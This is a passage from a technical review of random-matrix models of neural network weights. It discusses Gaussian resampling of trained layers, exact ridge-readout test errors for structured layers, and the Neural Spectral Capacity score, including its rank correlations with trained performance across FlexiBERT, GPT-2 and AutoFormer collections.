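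These figures are above 83%, which most classifiers built on fixed hierarchical features don't reach. But Guth and colleagues also cite an untrained, infinitely wide convolutional network that reached 90%, so 89% accuracy on this dataset doesn't require learned covariances. The stronger evidence is that the resampled network came closer to the trained one as the width increased, as the model predicts.

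The spectra support the same conclusion. Guth and colleagues estimated each layer's covariance from 50 trained networks and divided it out of the weights. In the sixth layer, more than 25% of the eigenvalues lay outside the Marchenko–Pastur bulk before this step and 8% afterwards. In the second and fourth layers, 2% and 4% remained outside. They conclude that in these networks the departures from the law come mainly from correlations between weights, not from the heavy-tailed entries that Martin and Mahoney had proposed. They say a statistical test would show that the corrected weights are not truly Gaussian.

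They also found that, during training, the weights grew along each principal direction of the final covariance, while their pattern across neurons in each direction hardly changed. The trained matrix was thus close to the initial matrix multiplied by $C^{1/2}$. This would explain why a Gaussian model fits, since dividing out the covariance nearly recovers the Gaussian weights from initialisation.

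The model fails for other networks. At small widths, the resampled networks lost much more accuracy. On ImageNet, the Gaussian version was inadequate at widths used in practice, even for scattering networks. A single Gaussian distribution also can't produce the filters of ordinary convolutional networks, many of which respond to edges of a particular orientation and scale. Guth and colleagues suggest mixtures of several Gaussians instead. Dandi and colleagues' analysis of a large gradient step gives a simple example, in which neurons with different values of $a_i$ move to different places along $\beta$ and form separate groups.

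A weaker form of the hypothesis, that the outputs of differently initialised networks agree up to a rotation, held in more cases. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the disagreement shrank with width in most layers, but in the last few it was still about as large as the outputs at the greatest width tested.

### Exact test errors for structured layers

If the weights are random apart from their covariance, one can also calculate a readout's error on new data. Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, derive this error for any fixed network with Lipschitz activation functions (those with bounded slopes). They train only the last layer, by ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared readout weights. They prove the formula in the proportional limit, and its general form allows a target that the layer's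 outputs cannot represent.

The case where they can represent it shows how the formula works. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the output covariance, $t_i$ the target's coefficient along eigenvector $i$, and $P$ the size of the penalty. The number of examples sets a cut-off $\lambda_0$ through

$$N=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_0}+\frac P{\lambda_0},$$

and the error on new examples, beyond the label noise itself, is

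$$\frac{1}{1-D}\left[\sum_i\frac{\lambda_0^2\,\lambda_i t_i^2}{(\lambda_i+\lambda_0)^2}+\sigma_y^2D\right],\qquad D=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2}{(\lambda_i+\lambda_0)^2}.$$

The readout learns the parts of the target along eigenvectors with $\lambda_i$ well above $\lambda_0$ and misses those along eigenvectors with $\lambda_i$ well below it. A layer that raises the eigenvalue of a direction relevant to the target therefore lowers the error for the same number of examples, even if it adds no information.

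To use this for a deep network one needs the covariance of its outputs. Schröder and colleagues calculate it one layer at a time, with the actual weight matrices:

$$\Omega_\ell\approx k_\ell^2\,W_\ell\,\Omega_{\ell-1}W_\ell^{\mathsf T}+r_\ell^2\,I .$$

Here $k_\ell$ is the average slope of the activation function and $r_\ell^2$ is the variance of its nonlinear remainder. This is Gaussian equivalence again, but with structured weights, which may be correlated between layers. The formula is proved for two layers and conjectured for more. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, the predicted errors matched those of a network with three tanh layers. Two of the layers shared weights, and the covariance of the third layer's weights depended on those shared weights.

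The recursion doesn't require random weights, so Schröder and colleagues applied it to trained networks. For three-layer ReLU networks trained on Gaussian data, the predicted error of a retrained readout closely matched the measured error, both before and after training. The trained layers also gave lower errors than ridge regression on the raw inputs at every sample size, although the network was in effect a linear map plus noise. Training had strengthened the useful directions relative to that noise. The error formula also worked well for networks trained on MNIST digits, provided the covariances came from data rather than the recursion.

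These successes are in the lazy regime, where the network remains nearly linear in its input. Schröder and colleagues say a structured Gaussian model may not be enough in the opposite case, a first layer after one very large gradient step.

### Predicting trained performance from initial spectra

Zhu and colleagues need no trained weights. They score each weight matrix by twice the information that the Marchenko–Pastur limit gives for a random layer with layer noise of variance 1. This score depends only on the matrix's shape and the variance of its initial entries. A network's Neural Spectral Capacity is the sum of the scores of all its weight matrices. Each attention head's query, key and value matrices count separately, and the activation functions do not affect the score. A computer can score 500 designs in two milliseconds without building any of them.

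The score differs from a parameter count because information grows with the number of directions and only logarithmically with the gain in each. A 2,000×2,000 matrix scores 1,161 and a 4,000×1,000 matrix scores 909, although both contain four million weights.

Zhu and colleagues compared the scores with the performance of trained networks from three collections. FlexiBERT contains 500 small language models, tested on a set of language tasks. The other two contain 200 variants of GPT-2 and 1,001 image classifiers called AutoFormer-Tiny. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the score puts all networks in the right order, was 0.884 for FlexiBERT, 0.968 for GPT-2 and 0.810 for AutoFormer-Tiny.

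Such a correlation could largely reflect size, since larger networks usually perform better. They therefore also looked only at pairs of FlexiBERT models whose parameter counts differ by less than 10%. For these pairs, Kendall's correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) was 0.505 for the score and 0.082 for the parameter count. Ignoring ties, this means the score ordered about 75% of the pairs correctly and the parameter count about 54%.

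That advantage is smaller when other measures of size are taken into account. Among FlexiBERT models with similar amounts of computation, the score's correlation fell to 0.298. For the GPT-2 variants, it was 0.329 after removing the effects of both parameter count and computation, lower than two rival scores at 0.382 and 0.377.

The score is also useful for design. Zhu and colleagues used it to choose which parts of the language model LLaMA-7B to remove, cutting it from 6.7 to 5.7 billion weights. The smaller model averaged 65.5% on eight reasoning tasks, compared with 63.8% for the best rival method and 69.7% for the full model. In a search over Transformer-XL designs, the one with the highest score had a perplexity of 23.09, against 23.28 for the standard design. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given depth and token-vector size, the score is highest when all the ordinary layers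 have the same width.

### Does the score measure information flow?

The formula behind the score gives the mutual information of one noisy layer. A network that applies several layers in turn can't pass on more information than its weakest layer does, so the total over layers is larger than the amount the network passes on. For example, ten square Gaussian layers with layer noise of variance 1 pass on less than 0.290 nats per input dimension, because the first layer alone passes on only that much, while the layers' capacities add up to 2.9.

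If the sum of the layer capacities described information flow, the smallest layer capacity should predict trained performance better than the sum does. Zhu and colleagues tested the smallest capacity and also the product of all the layer capacities. The table gives the rank correlations with trained performance.

| Models | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiBERT | 0.884 | 0.178 | 0.917 |
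| GPT-2 | 0.968 | 0.813 | 0.712 |
| AutoFormer-Tiny | 0.810 | −0.173 | 0.816 |

The minimum does badly partly because layers in these collections come in a limited number of shapes, so many networks have the same weakest layer. The 500 FlexiBERT models have only 22 different minimum scores, and 895 of the 1,001 image classifiers share a single one. Adding layers can lower the minimum but never raise it, while deeper classifiers in this collection tend to be more accurate, which accounts for the negative correlation. The GPT-2 variants provide a fairer comparison because the 200 models have 195 different minimum scores, and the minimum still does worse than the sum there.

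Residual connections let a signal bypass any one layer, so the weakest layer of a transformer need not be a bottleneck. The failure of the minimum therefore doesn't prove that information flow is irrelevant to performance. The success of the sum isn't evidence that information flow matters either, because no arrangement of the layers in sequence transmits the sum of their capacities. The product, which has no interpretation in terms of information flow, does slightly better than the sum on two of the three collections.

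Zhu and colleagues do not claim that a network's forward pass behaves like the noisy channel in the formula, and they call the summation an empirically motivated choice. The more cautious reading is that the score is a good measure of size that also rises with depth and with more balanced matrix shapes. This reading fits a check on 129 reduced versions of a trained LLaMA-7B, in which scores computed from the trained weights gave exactly the same ranking as scores computed from the matrix shapes. What the weights had learned therefore made no difference to the ranking.
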